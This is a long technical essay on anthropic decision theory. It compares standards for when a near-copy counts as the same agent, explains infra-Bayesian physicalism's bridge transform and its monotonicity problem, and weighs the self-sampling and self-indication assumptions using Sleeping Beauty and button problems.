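Suppose the agent in world 2 runs the original agent's program with one line altered. We could use any of four standards to judge whether she is an instantiation of the original agent: the same source code, the same output for every input, the same internal causal structure in Chalmers's sense, or a correlated choice at the button. Which standards she meets depends on what the altered line does.

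| Effect of the altered line | Same source code | Same input-output behaviour | Same causal structure | Correlated choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewords a comment that the machine ignores | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uses merge sort instead of insertion sort | No | Yes | Depends on the level of detail | Yes |
| Changes her favourite chess opening | No | No | No | Yes |
| Reverses her choice at the button | No | No | No | Yes, but in reverse |

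Source code is the strictest standard here, and it excludes agent 2 because of a comment that doesn't affect anything she does. It is also incomplete, because a world model contains matter rather than text, and we need an account of implementation to say which source code a machine is running. The "bridge transform" in infra-Bayesian physicalism is a formal proposal for doing this. If agent 2 has the original code but a faulty memory chip makes her act as if a line were different, the causal account implies that she is running another program. The mechanistic account lets us say instead that she is running the original program incorrectly, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts as an advantage.

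Under the causal-structure standard, whether the two sorting programs count as the same depends on how detailed the description is. They have the same structure if the description treats sorting as one step, but not if it includes each comparison. Chalmers cites a theorem that any two finite automata with the same input-output behaviour both implement a common, simpler automaton. At that level of detail, the causal standard is the same as the input-output standard, so anyone who wants a stricter causal standard has to say how much detail matters and why.

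The chess opening seems to me the most telling case. Agent 2 sees what the agent sees and does what the agent does, but three of the four standards exclude her because of how she would play chess, even though no game is taking place. That is a poor reason to call the button safe. The correlation standard correctly counts her as an instance, but it also counts the lamp. A better standard might require agent 2 to have the same evidence and to respond to it for the same reasons, at least in this decision. We would still have to decide how much detail must match, but only for the part of the program that makes the choice.

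An agent who cannot choose a standard can divide her credence among them. If she gives each of the four a probability of 1/4, her prior credence that agent 2 counts as her is at least 1/2 for the sorting change and 1/4 for the chess opening. Both are far above the 1/50 threshold at which she should stop pressing.

### Measures that come in degrees

Oesterheld had earlier tried to measure something similar by degrees. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, asks which patterns of cells in a cellular automaton have preferences, and what those preferences are. For a structure $s$ and a utility function $u$, he uses Bayes' rule:

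$$P(u \mid s) = \frac{P(s \mid u)\,P(u)}{P(s)}$$

Here $P(u)$ favours simple utility functions, and $P(s \mid u)$ is the probability that a roughly rational being who wanted to maximize $u$ would choose $s$. The structure's welfare is the average of all possible utility functions, weighted by $P(u \mid s)$. The value of a world's history is the sum of the welfare of every structure at every time. These probabilities measure how well a goal would explain the structure, and Oesterheld acknowledges that the structure has no "true intentions" for them to describe.

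One could replace the utility function with a program and ask how well "someone built this to run the agent's program" explains agent 2. To use invented numbers, suppose this hypothesis has a prior of 1/1000. Someone with that aim would build exactly this machine with probability one in ten thousand, and the machine would otherwise arise with probability one in a billion. The posterior is then about 99 percent. For Putnam's rock, if any rock would do, someone with that aim would have no reason to choose this one, so the posterior stays at 1/1000.

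This discounts arbitrary mappings well, but it does not reduce the rock's share to zero. When the shares are added up, a thousand rocks count for slightly more than one real agent. Oesterheld worried about a similar result in his own theory, in which trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total. He also noted that $P(s \mid u)$ seems to require solving the problem of rational choice. The version with programs needs an account of which machines serve the aim of running a program, but the measure was meant to provide that account.

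Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, which he first drafted in 2014, measures similarity between *mind-states*, or descriptions of a brain at a moment. The weight that someone in state $a$ should give to the utility of state $b$ is roughly

$$w(b \mid a) \propto 2^{-K(b \mid a)}$$

where $K(b \mid a)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces $b$ from $a$. He applies this to a teleporter that destroys a traveller's body and builds a replica on Mars. One compares the weight between the traveller's states before and after the trip with the weight between two states, equally far apart in time, of someone who stays at home. If the ratio is close to 1, teleportation can be an acceptable way to travel, and if it is close to 0, it is equivalent to suicide.

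This measure gives a near-copy very little weight, largely regardless of how the change affects her behavior. If it takes 30 bits to specify the altered line, agent 2's weight is about a billionth of an exact copy's, whether the line reverses her choice or never runs. The weight determines how much the agent should care about agent 2's welfare, but in the button problems the two agents already value every outcome equally. The agent needs a probability that she is agent 2, which this weight does not provide.

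Leuenberger agrees with Oesterheld that no experiment can decide between theories of this kind, since the only relevant observation is one's own present mind-state. He still proposes an answer, which is to average over all computable theories of the self, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. The resulting numbers depend on the choice of programming language, as the lengths of bridge hypotheses do.

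## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: a formal test of which programs a world runs

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* tests which programs a whole world runs, whereas Oesterheld's and Leuenberger's measures compare one physical object at a time with a goal or a mind. Roughly, a world runs a program if the world would have been physically different had the program given a different output. An agent that knows its own program can use the test to find out which worlds contain it, without a separate bridge hypothesis.

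### Beliefs as sets of probabilities

An ordinary Bayesian gives each event one probability. Some economists and decision theorists instead represent a belief by a set of probability distributions. The set is usually closed and convex, where convex means that it contains every weighted average of its members. According to *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), Levi called such a set a *credal set*, and Walley built a general theory around the idea. *Knightian uncertainty* is the name for this kind of uncertainty, where no single probability seems right.

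Suppose an agent knows only that between 30 and 60 percent of the balls in an urn are red. Someone offers it a bet that wins a dollar if the next ball is red and loses a dollar otherwise. The bet's expected value could be anything from −$0.40 to +$0.20. An infra-Bayesian agent judges an act by its lowest possible expected value, so it declines. It also declines the opposite bet, which could be worth anything from −$0.20 to +$0.40. A Bayesian who put the chance of red at 45 percent would take the opposite bet.

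The agent could average over the set and become a Bayesian again. In the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Daniel Filan asked what it would lose by doing so. Kosoy gave the example of a sequence of bits in which the even-numbered bits follow a pattern the agent could learn, but none of its hypotheses describe how the odd-numbered bits behave. A Bayesian who treats the odd bits as coin tosses may fail to learn even the pattern in the even bits, because its bad forecasts for the odd bits also affect which hypotheses it keeps. A credal set can constrain the even bits and leave the odd ones open. If the true environment is in the set, the agent can count on at least the worst-case value.

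*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls an environment *non-realizable* if the agent does not or cannot consider it possible at the start. An agent smaller than its world always faces a non-realizable environment.

The agent is not pessimistic about everything. It has an ordinary prior over hypotheses, and assumes the worst only within each one. Kosoy and Appel use losses instead of utilities, so the worst case is a maximum:

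$$\text{loss of policy } \pi = \sum_i \zeta_i \,\max_{\theta \in \Theta_i(\pi)} \theta(L)$$

Here $\zeta_i$ is the prior probability of hypothesis $i$, $\Theta_i(\pi)$ is the set of possibilities that the hypothesis allows if the agent follows policy $\pi$, and $\theta(L)$ is the expected loss under a possibility $\theta$ in that set. Each $\theta$ is a *contribution*, which is like a probability distribution except that its weights may add up to less than 1. If one of these sets contains a contribution, it also contains every smaller one. Losses are never negative, and missing weight counts as zero loss.

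### Computation and physics in one hypothesis

A hypothesis in this theory covers two subjects, the first of which is mathematics, or at least the part that computers can settle. Given a finite list of programs, each element of the set $\Gamma$ assigns an output to every program on the list. With one program that outputs 0 or 1, $\Gamma$ has two elements, and with ten such programs it has 1,024. At most one element gets every output right, but the agent doesn't know which because it cannot run every program. Even a program that never halts is assigned an output, which is harmless because nothing that happens in the world could contradict it.

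The other subject is physics, represented by a set $\Phi$ of possible physical states. A "state" may be a whole history of the universe. Each hypothesis has its own $\Phi$, so one hypothesis can describe tennis balls and another quantum fields.

A hypothesis $\Theta$ is a belief about pairs $(\gamma, \phi)$, with $\gamma$ from $\Gamma$ and $\phi$ from $\Phi$. The belief must be joint because computation and physics are linked. If someone types 7 × 9 into a working calculator, the digits on its screen depend on the product. Kosoy told Filan that without such links the theory would not work at all. The agent starts with a simplicity prior that includes hypotheses with many kinds of links and learns from experience which ones to rely on, so the designer does not have to specify them.

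### A lamp that depends on the agent, and one that does not

A simple example has a single program, the agent's own, with the input "you see a button". Its output is either "press" or "refrain", and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about which. The only physical fact is whether a lamp is lit. In the wired world, the lamp is lit if the output is "press" and dark if it is "refrain". In the unwired world, the lamp is dark either way.

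| World | Lamp | Outputs that fit the lamp | Must the world run the program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wired | Lit | Press | Yes |
| Wired | Dark | Refrain | Yes |
| Unwired | Dark | Press or refrain | No |

Putnam's rock fails this test because it warms up the same way whatever the agent's program outputs. Unlike the correlation standard, the test does not count the lamp as an instance of the agent. The lamp's state shows that the wired world runs the program, but the test does not identify any object in that world as the agent.

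The *bridge transform* is the general version of this test. It takes a belief about pairs $(\gamma, \phi)$ and returns a belief about triples $(\gamma, \alpha, \phi)$. The new item $\alpha$ is a set of elements of $\Gamma$, and represents what the physical facts settle about computation. If every element of $\alpha$ gives a program the same output, the world runs that program. A contribution $\theta$ over triples belongs to the transform of $\Theta$ if it meets two conditions:

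1. It gives weight only to triples in which $\gamma$ is a member of $\alpha$.
2. Take any function $s$ from $\Gamma$ to $\Gamma$. Replace each $\gamma$ by $s(\gamma)$, leave $\alpha$ and $\phi$ alone, discard the triples in which $s(\gamma)$ is not in $\alpha$, and then ignore $\alpha$. The result must belong to $\Theta$.

In symbols, with $\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma$ for the pairs in which $\gamma$ is a member of $\alpha$, the second condition is

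$$\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\;\chi_{\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma\times\Phi}\;(s \times \mathrm{id})_*\,\theta \;\in\; \Theta \quad \text{for every } s:\Gamma\to\Gamma$$

From right to left, the three operations change the outputs, discard the inconsistent triples and drop $\alpha$. The idea is that the hypothesis must still allow the outcome however we change the results of computations, as long as those results still agree with what the physical facts settle.

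In the wired world, suppose the output is "press" and the lamp is lit. To test the set $\alpha$ = {press, refrain}, let $s$ change "press" to "refrain". This gives "refrain" with a lit lamp, which the hypothesis rules out, so $\alpha$ can only be {press}. In the unwired world, the same change gives "refrain" with a dark lamp, which the hypothesis allows, so {press, refrain} passes. But {press} also passes there, because condition 2 discards any change to "refrain". The transform can therefore establish that a world runs a program, but never that it doesn't.

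Many cases lie in between. Suppose the lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if the output is "press" and 0.3 if it is "refrain". The two distributions overlap by 0.3 on "lit" and 0.1 on "dark", for a total of 0.4. Kosoy and Appel prove that this overlap is the largest probability the transform allows for the world not running the program. The lamp behaves as if it had a 0.6 probability of being wired to the program and a 0.4 probability of being independent of it.

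The result also depends on how much physical detail $\Phi$ records. Suppose a coin toss at the factory decided whether the lamp lights up for "press" or for "refrain". If $\Phi$ records only the lamp, it is lit half the time for either output, so the overlap is complete. If $\Phi$ also records the wiring, each physical state fits only one output, so the world must run the program. Kosoy and Appel don't want the transform to rule any program out, because a more detailed description might always show further programs running. For a similar reason, their agent applies the transform to each hypothesis separately before weighting them by the prior, since mixing them first could hide a link between outputs and physical states that each one contains.

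### How the agent finds itself

The agent's program, $G$, takes a history of actions and observations and returns the next action. In Kosoy's example, the agent checks whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It considers $G$ with "red room" as the latest observation, and on that input $G$ returns which hand to raise. If, under the hypothesis, the physical world would differ depending on which hand $G$ returned, then the world runs $G$ on that input, and the hypothesis predicts that the agent sees a red room.

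This replaces the troublesome evidence "I observe $o$" with "the world runs $G$ on $o$". The theory needs no list of physical objects to search through and no rule for which voltage is a 1. Kosoy and Appel prove that when there is a clean boundary between agent and environment, a selfish agent expects the same loss from each policy as it would under the Cartesian theory, provided nothing in the environment simulates the agent on histories that do not occur.

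Kosoy told Filan that an agent can more or less "safely ignore" a world that does not contain it. The agent chooses a policy in advance by comparing total losses. A world that does not depend on $G$ adds the same loss to the total for every policy, so it does not affect the choice, and the agent never has to give it a probability of 0. Hypotheses that predict the agent's existence therefore have more influence on its choices, which is how it can use a theory such as evolution that explains why it exists. A hypothesis under which the world runs $G$ on every possible input also typically has little influence, because everything happens whatever the agent does.

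All this assumes that the agent knows its own source code. Kosoy considers this a mild assumption for a computer program, since a program can obtain its own text by quining. It is a strong assumption for a person, or for a machine that has its source code but runs on faulty hardware. Kosoy and Appel listed uncertainty about the source code among the things they might have to add to the theory.

The assumption also counters the defence that AIXI should learn to reason like a physicalist because the Solomonoff prior gives some weight to every computable prior. A physicalist prior written in Cartesian form has to include the agent's source code, and AIXI has none because it is uncomputable. For computable agents, Kosoy and Appel argue that high intelligence requires a long program, so an intelligent Cartesian agent gives physicalism a small prior probability and needs a lot of data to learn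 it. An intelligent physicalist likewise gives dualism a small prior probability.

### One Button Per World

Kosoy and Appel do not discuss Oesterheld's button problems, and the following application is this report's own. Each of the two worlds is a hypothesis with a prior of 1/2. The loss is defined as 1 minus the number of utilons, so that it is never negative. Refraining then has a loss of 1 in either world, while pressing has a loss of 0 in world 1 and 51 in world 2.

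Suppose agent 2 does whatever $G$ outputs when it sees a button. World 2 then runs $G$ on that input. A policy of pressing has an expected loss of 25.5 and a policy of refraining has one of 1, so pressing is worse by 24.5, as before.

Now suppose that nothing in world 2 depends on $G$. World 2 then has the same loss $x$ under every policy, so the total loss is $x/2$ for pressing and $1/2 + x/2$ for refraining. Pressing is better by half a utilon, rather than the earlier 1, because world 2 keeps its weight. The choice is the same, but the physicalist agent does not have to believe that world 2 is not actual in order to press, only that its choice makes no difference there.

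For a near-copy, let $\delta$ be the amount by which "press" as $G$'s output raises the probability that agent 2 presses. Pressing is then better by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 50\delta)$$

and the agent presses only if $\delta$ is below 1/50. An EDT agent has the same threshold in One Button Per Agent. If the altered line in agent 2's program changes only her favourite chess opening, and the hypothesis includes the fact that the two programs agree about buttons, $\delta$ is 1 and the agent refrains. That seems the right answer, and three of the four standards for a near-copy missed it.

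Determining $\delta$ is difficult when the agent has no proof that the programs agree. The agent then has to judge what a slightly different program would have done if $G$ had given an output that $G$ may not in fact give. This is a mathematical question, and no experiment on agent 2 answers it directly. In the theory, the answer depends on the prior over joint hypotheses, which Kosoy and Appel have not yet specified beyond saying that it should favour simplicity. Still, this question is better than asking whether agent 2 is "really" the agent, because it concerns only what matters to the choice.

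### Why a single probability distribution will not do

The bridge transform needs Knightian uncertainty about what programs output. With ordinary probabilities, it implies that more or less every program is always running.

The unwired world shows why. Suppose the agent gives "press" a probability of 0.7 and "refrain" a probability of 0.3, and the lamp is dark in either case. Nothing depends on the output, so the transform ought to allow that the world does not run the program. Let $c$ be the weight on $\alpha$ = {press, refrain}, $m_p$ the weight on {press}, and $m_r$ the weight on {refrain}. Changing every output to "press" must give a result that the hypothesis allows, so $c + m_p \le 0.7$. Changing every output to "refrain" gives $c + m_r \le 0.3$. Adding the two,

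$$c + (c + m_p + m_r) \le 1$$

The bracketed term is the total weight. If it is 1, as in a proper probability distribution, $c$ must be 0, and the world runs the program with certainty. With Knightian uncertainty, the hypothesis also allows "press" with probability 1 and "refrain" with probability 1, so both limits rise to 1 and $c$ can also be 1.

Intuitively, someone who is already sure that 2 + 2 is 4 cannot describe a world in which the answer is 5, so they cannot ask whether anything in the world would have been different.

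Ordinary probabilities also distort the comparison of policies. To evaluate an act, the theory keeps only the possibilities in which $G$ outputs that act. It does not rescale their weights to sum to 1, as ordinary conditioning would. Suppose an agent faces only the harmful button and gives itself a 1 percent chance of pressing. The loss is then 0.01 × 51 = 0.51 for pressing and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for refraining, so the agent would press because it thought pressing was unlikely. If it has Knightian uncertainty about its own output, each act keeps its full weight, and the losses are 51 for pressing and 1 for refraining.

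### Acts that follow real memories

Kosoy and Appel reject the simplest way to evaluate a policy, which is to suppose that $G$ follows it on every possible input, because someone could run $G$ on false memories. An agent evaluated on what it does with false memories could not trust its memory, and so could not learn.

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the agent treats its act after a history as within its control only if the history is real. A history is real if the world runs $G$ on every earlier part of it and $G$ outputs the actions that the history records. If the agent uses a computer to test programs, the computer must also have returned correct results.

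Filan asked whether sleep or a general anaesthetic would break the chain. Kosoy replied that the continuity is logical, not physical, so a gap doesn't matter if the sequence of actions and observations resumes where it stopped. But the chain breaks if someone runs the agent on a memory of doing something it would never have done.

A variant of One Button Per World shows a drawback of the rule (this application, too, is the author's own). Suppose agent 2 is an exact duplicate, but someone assembled her a minute ago with invented memories that happen to match agent 1's. World 2 need not have run $G$ on the earlier parts of her history, so the rule does not treat the agent's policy as determining what she does. In the worst case, she presses the button no matter which policy the agent adopts. World 2 therefore adds the same loss to both policies, and the agent presses. But the duplicate runs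 the same program and presses as well, so the expected result is −24.5. An agent in this position who is unsure whether her memories are real has good reason to want a different rule.

Kosoy and Appel describe their definition as tentative. Their one result in its favour is that it depends only on what a policy does after histories that could really occur. Kosoy expected the definition to allow simple guarantees. For example, if an experiment would reveal which world is actual without any loss to the agent, the agent should do as well as if it had known from the start. The 2021 paper does not prove this.

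### What the agent cannot prefer

Different hypotheses describe the world with different physical states, so an agent that defined its values over those states would need a new rule for each hypothesis to connect them to the things it cares about. Kosoy and Appel instead define a loss that depends on which programs the world runs and what they output. Caring about another person then means caring whether the world runs certain programs, regardless of whether they run in a brain or in a simulation.

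The theory's most serious problem arises because the transform never establishes that a program is not running, and the agent assumes the worst. Suppose the agent assigns a loss of 10 to a world that runs a program in which someone suffers, and 0 to a world that doesn't. It can never exclude the loss of 10, so it counts 10 in every case, and the penalty has no effect on its choices. In general, the agent acts as if running more programs never makes a world worse. Kosoy and Appel call this the *monotonicity principle*.

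If a selfish agent can experience only a red room or a green room, and hates the green one, it must still rank a world with both experiences at least as high as a world with only the red one. It must rank a world with neither experience lowest. Death is therefore the worst outcome for a selfish agent, and an extra copy of itself can never be bad. Two such agents also cannot have exactly opposite preferences unless both are indifferent to which programs run.

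The principle also limits which button problems the theory can express. The calculations above hold if agent 2's press loses 50 utilons because it stops programs that the agent values. But if the loss comes from starting programs that suffer, the agent cannot count it and will press.

*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, a critical post from 2023, gives a starker case. An agent can get a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing him for a hundred years. The agent assumes the worst about everything it has not observed, so it supposes that the insides of quarks already contain countless copies of the same torture. If further copies of an experience add less and less to its badness, one more makes almost no difference. The agent does not suppose that quarks are also full of children eating ice cream, since that would be good, so the ice cream still counts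 as a gain and the agent accepts the trade.

The post argues that infra-Bayesianism in general is at fault. Kosoy replied that this follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows for any program to be running somewhere. That reply is correct, since infra-Bayesian agents learn limits on how bad things are, and a hypothesis could include a limit on what quarks contain. But infra-Bayesian physicalism is designed to make this assumption, so that finer descriptions can reveal new programs. Kosoy conjectures that this feature is important for learning but does not know whether it is necessary.

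In 2021 Kosoy and Appel offered four responses, roughly in order of plausibility: people may not be perfect physicalists, and their preferences may need a different theory; the formalism may be wrong; preferring death to a terrible life may express some belief that death is not the end; or perhaps one should accept the principle. The third response seems strained, because people who are sure that death is final can still think some lives worse than none. Kosoy and Appel also suggested that the principle might do little practical harm, since an agent would rarely have to choose between the end of everything and something worse. Even so, a theory of how to reason about one's place in the world should not imply that suffering is never worse than nothing.

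### The conservative bridge transform

In April 2025 Marcus Ogren published a repair based on Kosoy's mathematics. It replaces the original transform, now called *liberal*, with a *conservative bridge transform*, under which a program counts as running only if something in the hypothesis requires it to run.

In the unwired world, the liberal transform allows {press, refrain}, on which the program isn't running, and also {press} and {refrain}, on which it is. The conservative transform keeps only the possibilities with the largest sets $\alpha$, and so with the least computation. That leaves {press, refrain}, and the agent can conclude that the world does not run its program. In the wired world, the liberal transform allowed only one set for each state of the lamp, so the verdict does not change. (In full, the definition takes the maximal contributions, changes their outputs in every way that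 $\alpha$ permits, and then adds weighted averages, limits and smaller contributions.)

Ogren sets two conditions for a coherent belief about which programs run. The true results must be among those that the physical facts leave open, and if the belief leaves several results open, it must allow each of them to be the true one. An agent therefore cannot be certain that 7 × 9 is 63 unless something in the world computes it. Ogren proves that the conservative transform always produces a coherent belief and leaves coherent beliefs unchanged. The transform can therefore produce any coherent belief, including the belief that a certain program is not running. The monotonicity principle no longer follows, and an agent can prefer that a suffering program not run.

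Under the liberal transform, making a hypothesis more precise can only remove possibilities. Kosoy and Appel valued this property, and the repair gives it up. Suppose the agent in the unwired world becomes certain that its program outputs "press", while the lamp stays dark. The hypothesis now allows only one output, so $\alpha$ can only be {press}, and the conservative transform implies that the world runs the program, whereas before the agent became certain, it implied that the world did not. Ogren gives a counterexample with this structure. In 2021, Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar repair that also kept only the maximal possibilities. They set it aside because they expected the loss of this property to make learning harder in some way, but nobody has shown whether it does.

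It is odd that a world would start running a program because someone became sure of its output. Both transforms treat any claim about computation in a hypothesis as a fact that the physical world determines, which seems to make the test depend on the agent's opinions. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is part of the world. Once it has learned the output, its memory physically records that output, and a second agent that knows the first is rational has to agree. They conclude only that the facts may be objective "in a sense" and ask for a proper theory. Their reply works for a hypothesis whose physical states include the agent's memory. But in the lamp example, the physical state includes only the lamp, so the verdict changes without any physical change.

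Ogren considers the missing connection to learning theory the largest remaining gap. Researchers measure learning by *regret*, the difference between an agent's results and those of an agent that knew the truth from the start. Regret has no satisfactory definition for physicalist agents yet, so there is no proof that it stays small. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves bounds on regret for credal sets in a much simpler setting, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. It leaves reinforcement learning, where actions also change the agent's situation, to future work. No one has found a set of axioms that only one version of the bridge transform satisfies, either. Such axioms would be a reason to prefer that version to the other.

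Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle still reflects a real limit on learning. An agent can learn that a program is running, but it can't learn with confidence that one isn't. With the conservative transform, an agent can want a suffering program not to run but may never get good evidence that it has succeeded.

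## Several copies with the same evidence: how to count them

The bridge transform determines whether a world runs the agent's program, but not how many times. Even if the agent knows how many copies of itself each world model contains, it still has to decide whether a world with nine copies is more probable than a world with one.

### Two counting rules

For a world $w$, let $n(w)$ be the number of observers who have exactly the agent's evidence $o$, and let $R(w)$ be the number of observers in a chosen *reference class*, such as all humans. Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), you reason within each world as if chance had picked you from the reference class. The likelihood of $o$ is then the fraction of the class who have that evidence:

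$$P_{\text{SSA}}(w \mid o) \propto P(w)\,\frac{n(w)}{R(w)}$$

Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), a world gets more weight in proportion to the number of observers in it who might be you:

$$P_{\text{SIA}}(w \mid o) \propto P(w)\,n(w)$$

The copies within a world normally share its probability equally, as Adam Elga's indifference principle requires, although UDASSA gives them unequal weights.

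The smallest possible reference class contains only the copies. In that case $R(w) = n(w)$, so SSA eliminates the worlds without a copy and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer, 2015) describes the standard test case, the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads, they wake her on Monday only. On tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. *Halfers* think her credence in heads when she wakes should be 1/2, and *thirders* think it should be 1/3. SSA gives 1/2 if the reference class is her awakenings, and SIA gives 1/3.

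The main argument for halfing is that Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing about the coin when she wakes. This is also the best general argument for SSA. If two worlds were both certain to contain someone with your evidence, it is hard to see why extra people with that evidence should make one of them more probable.

Thirders point out that in a thousand runs of the experiment, about 500 awakenings follow heads and 1,000 follow tails. Halfers can reply that half of the *runs* are heads. Elga's argument for 1/3 does not rely on frequencies. If the coin landed tails, Beauty has no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday. If she learned that it was Monday, she should give heads a credence of 1/2, because the experimenters could wait until Monday night to toss the coin. The three possible awakenings must therefore be equally probable.

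David Lewis, a halfer, rejected the second step. He gave 1/2 to heads and 1/4 to each tails awakening, so his Beauty raises her credence in heads to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday. This is hard to accept for a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. *Double halfers* keep her credence in heads at 1/2 before and after she learns the day, as SSA with the smallest reference class implies.

Under double halfing, irrelevant details can change Beauty's credence in heads. In Titelbaum's variant, Technicolor Beauty, the experimenters randomly assign red paper to one day and blue paper to the other, and show Beauty the day's paper when she wakes. Suppose she sees red. On tails she was certain to see red once, but on heads she sees it only if Monday's paper is red. A standard double halfer's credence in heads therefore drops to 1/3, and blue paper would have the same effect. Conitzer (2015), in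 *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, notes that the philosopher Rachael Briggs counted this instability against halfing. The objection seems strong, because real awakenings always differ in some small way.

### Doomsday and the presumptuous philosopher

With a wide reference class, SSA leads to the *doomsday argument*. Suppose that before you consider your own place in history, you think it equally likely that 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live. You then learn that you are roughly the 100 billionth. One person has that birth rank under either hypothesis, but the reference class is a thousand times larger under the second. SSA therefore favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1, although you have learned nothing about wars, diseases or asteroids.

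SIA cancels this shift. A hypothesis with a thousand times as many people starts with a thousand times the weight, then loses that advantage when you learn your birth rank. But the same initial weight creates the problem in Nick Bostrom's case of the *presumptuous philosopher*. Physicists have two equally well-supported theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other, and they plan an experiment to decide between them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because the larger theory is already a trillion times as probable. Even if the experiment favoured the smaller theory, with only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the philosopher would still favour the larger theory by a million to one.

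The case works only if you might be one of the extra observers. Inhabitants of distant planets who can see that they are not on Earth add nothing to $n(w)$. The difficulty remains, however, because a theory can easily imply more planets just like ours. A thirder also cannot dismiss the philosopher as a separate problem, because a thirder would reason the same way about a Beauty who wakes a trillion times on tails.

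### Who belongs in the reference class

SSA's answers depend on the choice of reference class, which the rule does not determine. In *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom tries to use that freedom to avoid the doomsday argument. In his example, an incubator tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. On heads it creates one observer with a black beard and one with a white beard, and on tails only one with a black beard. They spend an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on. If the reference class includes all observers, one who sees that he has a black beard should lower his credence in heads to 1/3, by the same reasoning as in the doomsday argument.

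Bostrom applies SSA to *observer-moments*, short stretches of an observer's life, and lets the reference class vary from moment to moment. The moments in the dark form one class. The moments at which someone knows he has a black beard form another, and everyone in that class sees a black beard whichever way the coin fell, so his credence in heads stays at 1/2. Bostrom argues that separating the classes is not arbitrary, since the moments differ in what the observer knows about the coin.

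Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, objects that "observer" is not well defined, because he thinks consciousness has no sharp boundary in physics. He asks whether a short Python program that prints one of its own variables, or two mirrors facing each other, would count as observers. This problem affects SSA more than SIA, because SIA requires knowing only who has the agent's evidence, while SSA may also require counting observers who are nothing like her.

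*A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans 2026) argues against Lewis's position by supposing that Beauty has dreams. While she dreams, her credence in heads is 1/2. When the experimenters wake her, she learns that today is a day on which they wake her, and principles that Lewis's followers accept imply that her credence falls below 1/2. With two further assumptions about her credences while dreaming, it falls to exactly 1/3.

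Suppose Beauty dreams on both days however the coin lands, and gives each of the four coin-and-day combinations a credence of 1/4. When she wakes, she can rule out heads-and-Tuesday, so her credence in heads falls to 1/3. SSA gives the same result if the reference class includes dreaming moments, because the class is then the same size on heads as on tails. A halfer can exclude dreams from the class, but then Beauty's credence in heads depends on whether a dreamer counts as an observer.

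The smallest reference class avoids such questions but makes it difficult to learn from experiments. In a large enough universe, random fluctuations will produce someone with any given evidence, including a false memory of a laboratory result. Every theory of such a universe then has $n(w) \ge 1$, and SSA with the smallest class leaves their relative probabilities where they started. Tomasik finds a similar problem in a rule that Radford Neal proposed in 2006, under which one conditions on the fact that somebody with exactly one's own memories exists. If each of $N$ people has a tiny chance $\varepsilon$ of having those memories, the likelihood is

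$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^N \approx N\varepsilon$$

as long as $N\varepsilon$ is small. In a small universe Neal's rule therefore behaves like SIA, but in a vast one the likelihood approaches 1 under every theory.

### One copy or nine

The two rules can also lead to different decisions. World 1 has a prior of 0.99 and contains one copy of the agent, whose press creates 1 utilon. World 2 has a prior of 0.01 and contains nine copies. If all nine press, the total is −50, and each press contributes −50/9. The worlds contain no other observers, and all the copies care about the total. If the agent could choose a policy in advance for every copy, pressing would be worth

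$$0.99(1) + 0.01(-50) = +0.49$$

Under SIA, world 2 has a weight of $0.01 \times 9 = 0.09$ against 0.99 for world 1, so its probability rises to 1/12. An EDT agent expects the other copies to do as she does, and counts all nine presses:

$$\tfrac{11}{12}(1) + \tfrac{1}{12}(-50) = -3.25$$

She refuses. A CDT agent counts only her own press, and gets

$$\tfrac{11}{12}(1) + \tfrac{1}{12}\left(-\tfrac{50}{9}\right) \approx +0.45$$

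The table also includes the two decision theories with SSA, using the smallest reference class. Its last column gives the largest total loss in world 2 at which the agent would still be willing to press.

| Method | Probability of world 2 | Value of pressing | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy chosen in advance | 0.01 | +0.49 | 99 |
| EDT with SSA | 0.01 | +0.49 | 99 |
| CDT with SIA | 1/12 | +0.45 | 99 |
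| EDT with SIA | 1/12 | −3.25 | 11 |
| CDT with SSA | 0.01 | +0.93 | 891 |

An EDT agent who accepts SIA counts the nine copies in world 2 twice, once when she multiplies the world's probability by nine and again when she multiplies the effect of a press by nine. If each press in a world with $n$ copies has the value $v$, that world contributes $P(w)\,n^2 v$ to her calculation (before she rescales the probabilities), compared with $P(w)\,n v$ for the advance policy. A CDT agent who accepts SSA never multiplies by the number of copies, so the world contributes only $P(w)\,v$. She calculates +0.93 for pressing and presses, which happens to be right, but she would also press if the total loss were 500.

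It helps to imagine a hundred trials, ninety-nine with world 1 and one with world 2. If every copy presses, the total is 99 − 50 = +49. The trials contain 108 copies, and 49/108 is the CDT agent's +0.45, the average contribution of one press. The EDT agent's −3.25 is also an average over the 108 copies, but an average of what happens in each copy's whole world:

$$\frac{99(1) + 9(-50)}{108} = -3.25$$

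The single loss of 50 appears nine times in this sum, once for each copy in the world where it happens. That would be correct if each of the nine copies lost 50 separately.

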